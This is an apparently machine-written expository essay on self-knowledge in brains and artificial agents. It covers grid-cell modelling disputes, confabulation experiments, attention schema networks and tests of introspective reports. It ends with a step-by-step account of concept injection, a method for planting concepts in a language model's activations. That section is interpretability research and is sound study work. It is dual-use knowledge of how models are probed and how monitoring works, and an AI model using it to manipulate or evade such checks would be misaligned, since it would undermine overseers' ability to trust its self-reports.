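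Studies of people with brain injuries can test whether part of an agent works like the brain region it is based on. Without its Monitor, the Modular Agentic Planner often made illegal moves. If the Monitor does the job of the anterior cingulate cortex, people with damage there should also break the rules of the Tower of Hanoi unusually often. If they follow the rules but plan badly, the comparison with that region is probably wrong, even if the Monitor improves the agent's score.

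### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells sit in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. Neuroscientists think the cells help with path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. Someone who walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north can work out that the starting point is 5 metres away, even in the dark.

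In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported that units resembling grid cells had appeared in a network trained to do path integration. Other groups reported similar results. These results seemed to explain why brains have grid cells, since a network trained only to navigate had apparently developed the same solution.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network counted as having them if just one unit scored high enough.

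Whether grid cells appeared depended on how the researchers had the network output its position. Grid cells did not appear when the network output coordinates, or when its outputs were simple bumps of activity, each centred on one place. They appeared when each bump had a ring of suppressed activity around it. These outputs were supposed to imitate place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, but real place cells have no such ring.

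A network can efficiently reproduce many bumps with rings by using waves of about the same width as the bumps. Three sets of these waves crossing at 60 degrees add up to a hexagonal pattern, which becomes the best solution when activity can't fall below zero. The programmers' choice of bump width therefore sets the spacing of the grid. Animals have several groups of grid cells with different spacings, but these networks usually produced only one spacing.

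Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grid cells appear exactly when their theory predicts. Their *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) gives two conditions for hexagonal grids: the outputs have a suppressed ring, and activity can't be negative. It also reports that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, so both sides reject the original evidence.

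The theory explains the simulations well, but it also supports part of the criticism. Sorscher's team found hexagonal grids under the same conditions in a network that did no path integration. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues responded that the theory is really about the outputs researchers choose. They also found that grid cells appeared unreliably even under some conditions the theory favours, sometimes depending only on the random numbers used to start training.

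The same article criticises a common way of comparing networks with brains. In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks trained on path integration predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex very well. They used regression, which predicts each recorded neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that regression scores tend to rise with the number of dimensions in a network's activity, as measured by the participation ratio, and noted the same pattern in studies of monkey vision and human hearing. A network with more independent signals gives the regression more signals to combine, so it can score higher whether or not the brain uses the same signals.

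Feather's team, which includes Nayebi, replied that some networks predict the entorhinal cortex well despite having few dimensions. This is a good argument that the number of dimensions doesn't fully explain the scores, though it could still inflate many of them. Comparing each model with a random network that has the same number of dimensions would help to show how much of the model's score comes from dimensions alone.

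In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) think that path integration does explain an important feature of grid cells. In an animal, the cells within a group share a spacing and orientation, and their patterns differ only by a shift. A step north therefore has the same effect on the group wherever the animal is. Models that only encode position tend to produce grids rotated by about 30 degrees relative to one another, while adding path integration lines them up. To produce several groups with different spacings, a model also needs an objective that rewards it for separating places with similar codes rather than places it can already tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington helped develop one of the two models they credit with this result, so they have a stake in the explanation, but it does account for findings on both sides.

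Their review also describes perturbation experiments in which two groups found, surprisingly, that networks of the standard kind can still do path integration without their grid cells. The networks seem to rely instead on units that respond to position in stripes. In mice, by contrast, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other cells that respond to position made path integration worse. Sorscher's team considered the evidence from animals limited, because it is hard to disturb only grid cells. Still, Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and these networks appear to use fundamentally different mechanisms, even though both contain grid cells.

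### Why many models fit the same data

A model usually has more unknown numbers than the data can determine. Suppose a neuron's firing rate equals the strength of its input synapse multiplied by its own excitability, and the measured rate is 6. A strength of 2 with an excitability of 3 fits, but so does a strength of 1 with an excitability of 6. Repeating the measurement won't distinguish the two cases, but injecting one unit of current directly into the neuron will, because the current bypasses the synapse and produces a rate of 3 in the first case and 6 in the second.

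*Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes this problem in models of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampal region that helps keep similar memories apart. The study found 47 sets of synaptic strengths that met its criteria. Four of the resulting models had similar activity and performance but very different connections. In one of them, mossy cells, a class of neurons, never fired. Silencing these cells would change nothing in that model, but it could change how the others behave.

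Making the task harder solves only part of the problem. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including path integration. Networks trained on more complex tasks had more similar activity but more varied connection strengths. A researcher could therefore learn something general about the activity a task requires but still be wrong about the connections that produce it.

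A connectome, or wiring map, narrows the possibilities for a network's activity, but often not enough to predict it. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" stands in for a real brain, and a "student" has the same wiring but starts with different values for the properties that the map leaves out. Their fuller study, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that a student can learn the teacher's task and still have different internal activity. Training the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can remove the difference, even in unrecorded neurons.

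The number of recordings a student needs depends on the number of dimensions in the teacher's activity, not the number of neurons. If the activity of 100,000 neurons is made up of different mixtures of only three shared patterns, recording three well-chosen neurons can be enough to determine each pattern's strength at a given moment. Identifying the underlying properties takes more data, but the number of recordings stays manageable for the same reason. The theory can also help researchers choose the most useful neurons to record.

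This is encouraging for fly research, which has complete wiring maps but few recordings, but less so for research on the human brain, which has no such map. The theory also assumes that the student has the right wiring and the right kind of neurons, so the method could not have revealed the electrical synapse missing from Minnick's model.

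## Whether an agent could know its own mechanism

Researchers who have an animal's complete wiring map, or every number in an artificial network, can still get its mechanism wrong. Whether an agent could understand its own mechanism better depends on three questions. The first is whether it can contain a full description of itself, and mathematicians showed in the 1930s that it can. The second is whether it can use such a description to predict what it will do, and logic limits how far it can. The third is whether an agent built like a human would have access to the description or the predictions. That depends on how well people know their own minds, which psychologists have argued about since the 1970s.

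### A program that contains its own description

A perfectly detailed map of a room, pinned to the wall of that room, would have to show the map, the map within the map, and so on without end. This makes it tempting to think that nothing can contain a complete description of itself. Computer programs can, and these two lines of Python print exactly themselves:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
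```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name s. The template has a gap, marked %r, where its own text belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The code \n starts a new line, and %% prints as a single %. The program avoids the endless regress because it never stores a full copy of itself. It stores one part and uses it twice, as the template and as the text that fills the gap.

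Stephen Kleene proved a general version, the recursion theorem, in 1938. Take any program Q that receives the text of a program and some data y, and does something with them, such as counting the program's instructions or searching it for errors. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program p that does to y whatever Q would do if someone handed it p's own text:

p(y) = Q(p, y)

To build p, let x[x] be the program x with its first input fixed as x's own text. Let A be a program that takes x and y, computes the text of x[x], and runs Q on that text and y. Then p is A[A]. When p receives y, it computes the text of A[A], which is its own text, and runs Q on that text and y.

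An agent that runs as a program can therefore have its complete code available to reason about. But the theorem shows only that such programs exist, not that an agent will acquire its own description by learning. An agent could also have its code without understanding it, just as the two lines above print themselves without understanding Python. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory.

### How much room a self-description needs

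Shiu's simulated fly brain has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A simple way to describe its wiring is to list the sending and receiving neuron for each synapse. Seventeen bits are enough to number 131,072 neurons, so each synapse takes two 17-bit numbers, or 34 bits, and the whole list takes 1.7 gigabits, or about 210 megabytes.

A cheap phone could hold this list, but the simulated brain has nowhere to store it. The model does not learn, so its wiring never changes. During a run, almost nothing varies except each neuron's voltage and recent input. These 254,800 numbers, at 32 bits each, hold about 8 million bits, roughly a two-hundredth of what the list needs. Their values also fade within tens of milliseconds.

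Because the order of the list doesn't matter, a better code could ignore it and use only about 10 bits per synapse. The total would then be about half a gigabit, which is still 60 times too much.

The simulated brain could not use Kleene's trick either. A computer can read a program's text as data, but a neuron only receives spikes and can't look up the strength of a synapse elsewhere in the brain. *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) makes a similar point about people. Everyone's brain has a complex pattern of blood flow, but nobody can report their own, because no neurons encode it in a form that thought and speech can use.

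Any model of itself that such a brain holds in its activity must therefore be far smaller than the brain. It has to leave things out or rely on regularities, as Lappalainen's group did by assuming that neurons of the same type are alike.

A small self-model may still be accurate and useful. A map of an underground railway omits nearly everything about a city, but passengers can still use it to find the right station. The calculation also doesn't limit an agent that can open a file stored outside its simulated brain. A brain that learns is a different case because it can store information in its synapses, though storing a description of its wiring there would change that wiring.

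### Predicting one's own next move

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine could not fully predict its own future, even if it obeyed strictly deterministic laws. To make the prediction, it needs an up-to-date record of its own state, but making the record changes that state, so the record is always out of date. A machine that predicts itself by simulation must also run the simulation faster than it acts. Shiu's model runs far more slowly than a living fly, so a fly that relied on it would receive each prediction long after the predicted behavior.

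Donald MacKay, a physicist who turned to brain research, gave a different argument in 1960. Suppose a scientist works out exactly what state a woman's brain will be in a minute from now and shows her the description. If she believes it, the new belief changes her brain, so the description is no longer accurate. The scientist could instead write a description that will be true if she believes it. MacKay argued that this description would be false if she did not believe it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. The problem does not arise if the scientist keeps the prediction secret.

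An agent's prediction about its own behavior can change that behavior, so whether it can make a correct prediction depends on how it reacts. Suppose an agent always works on a task for 30 minutes plus half the time it predicted. If it predicts 40 minutes, it works for 50 and is wrong. If it predicts 60, it works for 60 and is right. But an agent that always chooses a different door from the one it predicted can never be right. Kleene's theorem shows how to build such an agent for any predictor. The agent obtains its own code, runs the predictor on it and does the opposite of what was predicted, so no predictor can be right about every agent that can run it.

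These arguments apply only to complete predictions that reach the agent before it acts and influence what it does. People often predict themselves well enough for practical purposes, as when someone keeps biscuits out of the house because they expect to eat them. A software agent could run a copy of itself with the same inputs on a faster computer and let someone else read the result.

An agent may become easier to predict by learning to predict itself. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained networks to predict the activity of their own inner layers. The networks became simpler and more regular, perhaps because simple activity is easier to predict.

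### What people know about their own choices

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

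In another experiment, students memorised word pairs and later answered questions. Nisbett and Wilson expected the pair "ocean–moon", for example, to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. But the students usually gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read about an experiment often named the same causes as those who had taken part. This suggested that the participants were applying common-sense theories about behaviour rather than observing their own minds.

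Critics replied that some of these tests required knowledge that no participant could have. The effect of position appears only when researchers compare many shoppers' choices. A shopper who examined the stockings from left to right and liked the last pair best may have described her own thinking correctly without knowing why the last pair seemed better.

Petter Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 volunteers pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Volunteers noticed the switch immediately on only 13 per cent of these trials, and the figure was no more than 26 per cent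 even when it included volunteers who said later that they had suspected something.

Most of the others defended a face they had not chosen. One man said he had chosen a woman because he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one acted, made up without access to the real cause. The volunteers explained switched and genuine choices in similar detail and with similar confidence, so a listener could not easily have told the explanations apart. But the experiment doesn't show that people invent their reasons when nobody has tricked them. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confabulation to decisions made on weak internal evidence, and a choice between two similar faces may often be one of those.

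The most vivid cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of them, known as P.S., two pictures at once. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a shovel. The shovel matched the snow, but P.S. explained that people need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow, yet it produced a plausible reason, and he didn't notice that anything was missing. Few people have had this operation, and their brains were unusual even before it, but the case shows that an explanation can feel complete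 to the person giving it even when it leaves out the real cause.

Damage to the visual cortex can leave a person able to do a task but less able to judge how well they are doing it. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reviews a 2011 experiment with a man known as GY, who could respond correctly to things in the blind half of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. After each judgment, GY could bet that he was right or take a coin flip. He bet on himself about equally often in both halves, 66 and 69 per cent of the time. But his bets matched his accuracy better in the normal half (a correlation of 0.52 against 0.30), and this held in a comparison where his judgments were more accurate in the blind half.

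People are much better at explaining some ordinary choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each with nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate the weights participants had actually used. The correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

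Up to half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding them lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The participants could also have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered, as an outsider could from seeing them. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to someone else and paid that person for accurate guesses of the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants, so introspection seems to have helped.

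Earlier studies of such choices found less self-knowledge, partly because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, only 40 per cent of people did, while the rest used shortcuts. People were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used than about how much weight they had given each attribute.

These findings are compatible with those of Nisbett and Wilson. A person choosing a home from a list of attributes has to attend to what determines the choice and can report it afterwards, whereas a shopper choosing stockings has no such reason to attend to their position.

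### Would a faithful copy inherit human blind spots?

Suppose researchers one day emulate the brain of a shopper who took part in the stockings experiment. A faithful emulation would reproduce both her choice and the process by which she explained it. She didn't mention position because nothing in her brain passed that information to the processes that produced her speech. The emulation would have the same gap, so it should also praise the fabric and deny that position mattered, and a correct answer would suggest that it had copied her brain inaccurately in this respect.

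The argument is sound for a copy that is accurate at the level where the gap arises. It applies less to agents that borrow only part of the brain's design, such as the Modular Agentic Planner, whose developers can log every message between its modules. The argument doesn't imply that an accurate copy would be wrong about everything. A copy of one of Morris's participants should be about as accurate as the original.

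A harder test is to give the emulated shopper an extra channel for reading her own code and a record of all her simulated neurons. Ordinary computers already monitor themselves in ways people cannot. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, point out that a personal computer easily tracks how much memory it is using and when each file last changed, whereas people cannot tell by introspection how much energy a thought takes or when they acquired a belief.

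The shopper could read some things directly from the record, such as the order in which she examined the stockings, but not why she chose the last pair. As Jonas and Kording found with their processor, a complete record of a system's activity may not show how the system works.

The shopper could learn more by starting many copies of herself from a state saved just before the choice, rearranging the stockings and seeing what each copy picked. If the copies usually favoured whatever lay on the right, she would have good evidence that position had influenced her. A human shopper can't do this, because nobody can return a brain to an earlier state.

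The extra channel therefore removes the blind spot only partly. The emulated person's brain would still produce its quick explanation about the fabric, and she might well give that answer without checking the record, since confabulation doesn't feel like guessing. The builders would also have to change how she forms explanations, which would make her less like a human. Experiments can test whether an agent's reports really draw on its internal states, and researchers have begun running them on language models, but whether such access is safe is a separate question.

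### A simplified model of attention

With his attention schema theory, Michael Graziano tries to explain why people have a self-model and why it misleads them. Attention, in his sense, is the process by which some signals in the brain grow stronger than competing ones and influence behavior more. Graziano proposes that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, the attention schema, just as it controls the arm using a body schema. The body schema includes the arm's position and joints but not its muscles or blood vessels. It can also be wrong, as when people who have lost an arm still feel it.

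The model could also help predict one's own behavior. *The attention schema theory*, an earlier statement of the idea, gives the example of a dieter who knows not to stand beside the dessert tray at a party because they can predict where their attention will go and what they will do as a result.

Graziano argues that when someone says "There's an apple", the statement depends on information about the apple in their visual system, and when they add "and I have a conscious experience of it", that statement must also depend on information in the brain. Whatever this information describes should be able to affect neurons, roughly resemble consciousness as people describe it, and change when their reports of consciousness change. Attention meets all three conditions. It strengthens signals between neurons, it seems to take hold of one thing after another, and people rarely report being conscious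 of something they aren't attending to at all. The brain's model of attention, the attention schema, omits the details of neurons and synapses because controlling attention doesn't require them. People who rely on this schema therefore describe consciousness as an intangible inner presence.

If this is right, an agent with a human-like self-model would know roughly what it was attending to but not how its attention worked, so it would sincerely describe itself in misleading terms. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) imagines such an AI saying that it feels it has a mind focused on the user's words. According to the theory, this would not be a lie, because the AI would be reporting what its self-model contains.

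The best evidence for the theory is that people have trouble controlling their attention to things they are not aware of. Something they don't consciously see can still draw their attention, but they can't deliberately sustain or suppress that attention. Thorat and Chopra find that attentional control is one of the abilities most clearly linked to awareness. They warn that awareness may not cause the control, since both could result from some other process.

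They also think the theory does not yet explain why experience seems impossible to reduce to anything physical, and cite similar criticisms by David Chalmers and François Kammerer. The body schema leaves out the arm's bones and muscles, but hardly anyone concludes that arms are non-physical. Missing detail may explain why people cannot describe how their attention works, but not why so many are convinced that no mechanism could account for their experience.

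### Networks with an attention schema

Researchers have tested the theory's claims about control by building small artificial agents. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained one to catch a falling ball with a paddle. The agent saw a 10-by-10-pixel grid that was mostly random noise, and it could move a 3-by-3-pixel spotlight inside which the picture was clear. It earned points for keeping the spotlight on the ball and for catching it at the bottom. A second grid, the attention schema, showed the agent where its spotlight was.

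After 150,000 training games, the agent scored about 3.5 out of a possible 5 points for tracking the ball. An agent trained without the second grid scored about 0.4. It could in principle have tracked the ball, because the clear patch in the noisy picture showed where the spotlight was. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or longer training might have closed the gap.

The earlier agent started with a ready-made attention schema. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether an agent would develop one itself. Their agent played a similar game, but the second grid contained a black square that the agent could move freely, with no built-in link to the spotlight.

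| Version of the agent | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the square as it has learned to | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Square removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Trained with a square that always copies the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent had learned to use the square to keep track of its own attention. A separate network could work out the spotlight's exact position 60 per cent of the time from the picture alone and 81 per cent of the time when it also had the square. The square did not simply copy the spotlight, but an agent with a perfect copy did no better. The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise, when the picture gave poor clues about where the spotlight was. A partial self-model can therefore be useful if it supplies information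 the agent can't easily get elsewhere.

Knowing its own attention might also help an agent understand others. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) found in preliminary experiments that groups of agents performed best when each agent used its attention schema as part of a recurrent system for controlling its own attention.

Farrell and colleagues took this further with networks that classified pictures. One network had to judge whether a record of another network's attention was genuine or scrambled, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The judging network was right 81 per cent of the time when both networks had a schema and 53 per cent when neither did. Most of the benefit came from giving the observed network a schema. Accuracy was 71 per cent when only that network had one and 55 per cent when only the judging network did. The schema made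 a network's attention easier for other networks to interpret, but it did not help the network classify pictures.

Engineers have since tried the idea in more practical systems. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) adds an attention schema to transformers and reports better performance on vision tasks and in preliminary language experiments.

None of these experiments tests Graziano's explanation of why people say they are conscious, because none of the agents describes itself. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" when they consider whether their agent is conscious. The agent has a simple version of the information that they think underlies human claims about consciousness, but it cannot make such a claim. It also has information about where its spotlight is, but none about the three layers of neurons that move it.

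### A program puzzled by its own colours

*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a program that makes claims about its experience. Buck Shlegeris wrote it to test ideas from illusionism, the view that consciousness is not what it seems to be. The program represents each colour it "sees" as a number from 0 to 255, with 20 standing for red. It stores these numbers in memory but answers questions using a general-purpose reasoning program called Z3, which receives only the sizes of the differences between colours.

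The program can therefore report whether two colours were the same, or whether the first was more like the second or the third. But if someone asks whether the fourth colour was 20, it answers that it doesn't know. It judges that each colour has its own definite quality that it cannot put into words. People say something similar about red, which they can compare with orange but struggle to describe to someone who has never seen it.

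The program also concludes that another agent might see all the colours the other way round. Suppose the program has seen colours 20, 40 and 200, which differ by 20, 160 and 180. If another agent saw them as 235, 215 and 55, the differences would be the same, and the two agents would agree on every comparison. Philosophers call this possibility an inverted spectrum.

A third judgment is that an agent can be wrong about the world but not about its own experience. Shlegeris based this on a proposal by Kammerer. Under the program's rules, an experience is mistaken when the agent is affected as it would be by the real thing, but the real thing is absent. Someone who hallucinates an apple, for example, is affected as if an apple were there. To be mistaken about experiencing red, an agent would have to be affected as if it were experiencing red, without experiencing it. But the rules also say that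 being affected in that way is the experience, so the program derives a contradiction and concludes that such a mistake is impossible.

The program shows that very simple machinery can produce conclusions that have puzzled philosophers. It does not show that people reach them the same way, because Muehlhauser and Shlegeris chose the rules with these conclusions in mind. Anyone who opens the program's memory can solve its first puzzle by finding the number 20 there. If Shlegeris connected the memory to Z3, the program could answer the question about the fourth colour. The extra channel would work for this agent because the missing fact is a single number that needs no interpretation.

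Muehlhauser does not think the program is close to deserving moral concern. He had hoped that later versions would reproduce more features of human consciousness until critics struggled to name a missing one. He gave up the project after finding that most of the work went into getting the theorem prover to work properly, and that writing the code clarified the theories less often than he had expected. Shlegeris adds that the program's logic could not represent a default belief that someone abandons after hearing an argument, which is how he thinks most people come to accept the possibility of an inverted spectrum.

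### Forms of introspection that humans lack

Kammerer and Frankish suggest asking what forms introspection could take in any mind, not only how it works in people. They define it as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour as it acts. To add such a process to an agent, a builder would have to decide how directly it should connect to the states it represents, whether its output should be more like a belief or a sensation, and how far the agent could change how the process works. An indirect version in a person might monitor their behaviour for signs of anger, such as a raised voice, and make them see the colour red.

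The builder would also have to choose the terms in which the agent understands itself. Kammerer and Frankish imagine a "neuralist", which perceives its own states as firing rates and dopamine levels, and a "controller", which perceives only what it can do. A person would notice that they remember a card's PIN, while a controller would notice that it can withdraw money. An agent might also have several independent ways of monitoring itself. This could be useful for software that has to detect intruders, since an attacker might disable one monitor but not all.

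In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Stoljar objects that this definition is too broad to define a subject of research. He invents "bistrospection", the process by which a system represents local restaurants in a way it can use to control its behaviour. The term would cover both a person searching for restaurants on a phone and aliens who mistake a restaurant for a fuel store. Studying one would reveal nothing about the other. Stoljar thinks the many ways of representing one's own mental states may have just as little in common.

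He proposes a narrower definition, in which introspection represents only conscious states and uses a different process from those people use to understand others. This would rule out some cases that interest Kammerer and Frankish, such as a person who works out their own motives with the same common-sense psychology they apply to a neighbour. It would also rule out the emulated shopper's extra channel, because she could read a record of someone else's simulated brain in the same way. Under the broader definition, the channel could count as introspection if it was fast enough to guide her behaviour.

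The narrower definition is impractical for someone who wants accurate reports from an agent, because it makes introspection depend on whether the agent is conscious, which nobody knows how to establish. But Stoljar is right that two processes may both be called introspection and have little else in common, so evidence that one is reliable should not count as evidence that the other is.

Dołęga's *Models of introspection vs introspective devices* raises a more technical problem by applying the scheme to working models. In one model, an artificial network tries to detect a stimulus, and a second network compares the first one's input and output and bets on whether it was right, much as GY did. The second network is wired straight to the first, but the part that places the bet receives only the result of the comparison, so Dołęga classes the access as indirect. Dołęga finds that the access in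 another model could count as direct or indirect, depending on which of the model's stages one considers more important. A builder who promises an agent with direct access to its own workings would have to specify which part has access to what.

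## Testing what an agent reports about its own workings

An agent with access to some of its internal states may still explain itself badly. Its explanation could be based on knowledge of those states or could be a plausible story, like the reasons people gave for choosing photographs they had not chosen. Both can sound equally convincing, so asking more questions won't tell a tester which it is. The tester has to learn the true answer some other way, then change the agent's internal state and see whether the explanation changes with it.

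### Four conditions for a self-report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions that a report must meet to count as introspective awareness. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wrote them for language models, but they suit any agent that can describe itself.

An agent's description of its own state can be tested against four conditions. The first is accuracy: the description must be true. The second is grounding: the description must depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The third is internality: the state must influence the description from inside the system, not through the agent reading its own earlier output. The fourth is metacognitive representation: the agent must register that it is in the state, rather than the state producing the words directly.

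Suppose someone asks an agent what is on its mind, and it answers "I'm thinking about the sea". The same answer can meet all four conditions or none of them:

| How the answer came about | Accurate | Grounded | Internal | Registers its own state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing inside the agent represented the sea, but the answer sounded good | no | no | no | no |
| Something did represent the sea, but the agent always gives this answer | yes | no | no | no |
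| That activity made the agent write about waves, and it drew its answer from what it had written | yes | yes | no | no |
| That activity supplied the word "sea" once the agent had begun "I'm thinking about" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The agent registered that it was thinking about the sea, then answered | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A tester can work through the conditions in this order:

1. Record the internal state, or set it deliberately, so that the right answer is known.
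2. Ask the agent about the state and compare its answer with the truth.
3. Change the state while keeping the agent's input the same. The answer should change too.
4. Give the same input and the agent's earlier output to an outsider, either a person or a simple program. If the outsider does as well, the agent may not be using any inside information.
5. Ask something that the state does not answer by itself, such as whether anything unusual is happening.
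6. Repeat the question when nothing has changed, and ask other questions whose answer is plainly no, to count false alarms.

The fifth step gives only indirect evidence of the last condition. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments with Claude do not directly demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

### Small agents with known insides

These tests are easiest to judge in an agent whose parts all have a known function. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built such an agent. It moves around a grid, sees a faint cue of one of two kinds, and goes to one of two places to show which kind it saw. On half the trials it can then bet on its answer by giving a confidence above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bet gains a point if the answer was right and loses one if it was wrong. A lower confidence is a pass and scores nothing.

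The agent keeps information about the cue in a workspace with four slots. A separate self-model never sees the grid. It receives 89 numbers describing the workspace, the agent's memory, its intended action and two measures of uncertainty, and condenses them into 64. The confidence output reads only those 64 numbers, while the part that chooses the answer reads the workspace directly. Phua trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's own answer would be right, then set the self-model's numbers to zero without any retraining. These are averages over 20 separately trained agents:

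| | Self-model working | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 92% | 50% |

Without the self-model, the agent's confidence stayed near 0.54 on every trial. That is just above the threshold for betting, so the agent should bet on almost every trial, however faint the cue.

Phua compares this to blindsight. The comparison is loose, because the bets of GY, the man with blindsight, still followed his accuracy to some extent, while the agent's confidence contained no information about its accuracy. The wiring guaranteed this result, since the confidence output had no other source. When Phua left the self-model intact and disabled the workspace, the agent's confidence again became useless as a guide (49 per cent). This result was less obvious in advance, because the agent could have become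 wrongly confident with nothing to contradict its answers.

The intact agent's confidence is therefore accurate and depends on its internal state, but it may not be a report of that state. A faint cue makes a wrong answer more likely, so an agent could bet well just by reporting how faint the cue was. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) recommends using methods from research on human confidence to distinguish introspection from first-order processes like this one, and from a general habit of answering one way.

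A second small agent shows how poorly behaviour can reveal an internal state. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) bases it on the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's theory that sensation arises when an animal's response to a stimulus feeds back and sustains itself. The simplest version of the agent reacts only to what it currently senses. Another adds a loop that returns part of the recent signal as input, so the signal outlasts its cause. The full version also has "affect", a stand-in for the body's resources. Pleasant cues replenish it, harmful ones drain it, and it counts towards the score of each possible action.

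Sanyal made each version touch a hazard once, removed the hazard, and recorded the actions it planned over the next 200 steps:

| | Signal remaining after the hazard | Steps of planned caution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loop nor affect | about 0 | 5 |
| Loop | 0.24 | 5 |
| Loop and affect | 0.15 | 90 |

More of the signal remained in the agent with only the loop, where it had no effect on caution, than in the most cautious agent. Anyone who watched only the agents' behaviour would wrongly conclude that the signal lasted longest in the most cautious one.

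Cutting the loop partway through a run reduced the remaining signal by 20 per cent in the version with the loop alone and by 28 per cent in the full version. Sanyal accepts that this is partly circular, because the loop was there to make the signal last. The full version also kept choosing a scenic route when the dull one was newer to it, which under Humphrey's theory would count as a sign of enjoying sensation for its own sake. But scenic cues replenish the agent's resources, so its scoring rule already favoured that route.

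Neither Phua nor Sanyal claims that these agents are conscious. Researchers can use the agents to practise the tests on systems where the right answer is known, but the results can't show that a larger system contains anything like a self-model or that its reports would depend on one.

### Planting a concept in a language model

Most evidence about self-reports comes from language models, which do not copy brain mechanisms. They can answer questions in words, and researchers with access to them can alter any number inside them. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes a long list of numbers for each token, known as activations, through a stack of layers that each modify the list. Lindsey's method, concept injection, changes these numbers while the text stays the same:

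1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for other words in the same request. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that stands for bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers inject a "thought" on half of the trials. Ask whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. On injection trials, multiply the bread vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, add nothing.
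5. Count a success only if the model reports an injection before mentioning bread, names the right concept and stays coherent.

Real models have thousands of activations for each token, but suppose a model had only three. If they were (4, 1, 3) for bread and (3, 1, 1) on average, subtracting the average would give a bread vector of (1, 0, 2). At strength 2, the researcher would add (2, 0, 4).

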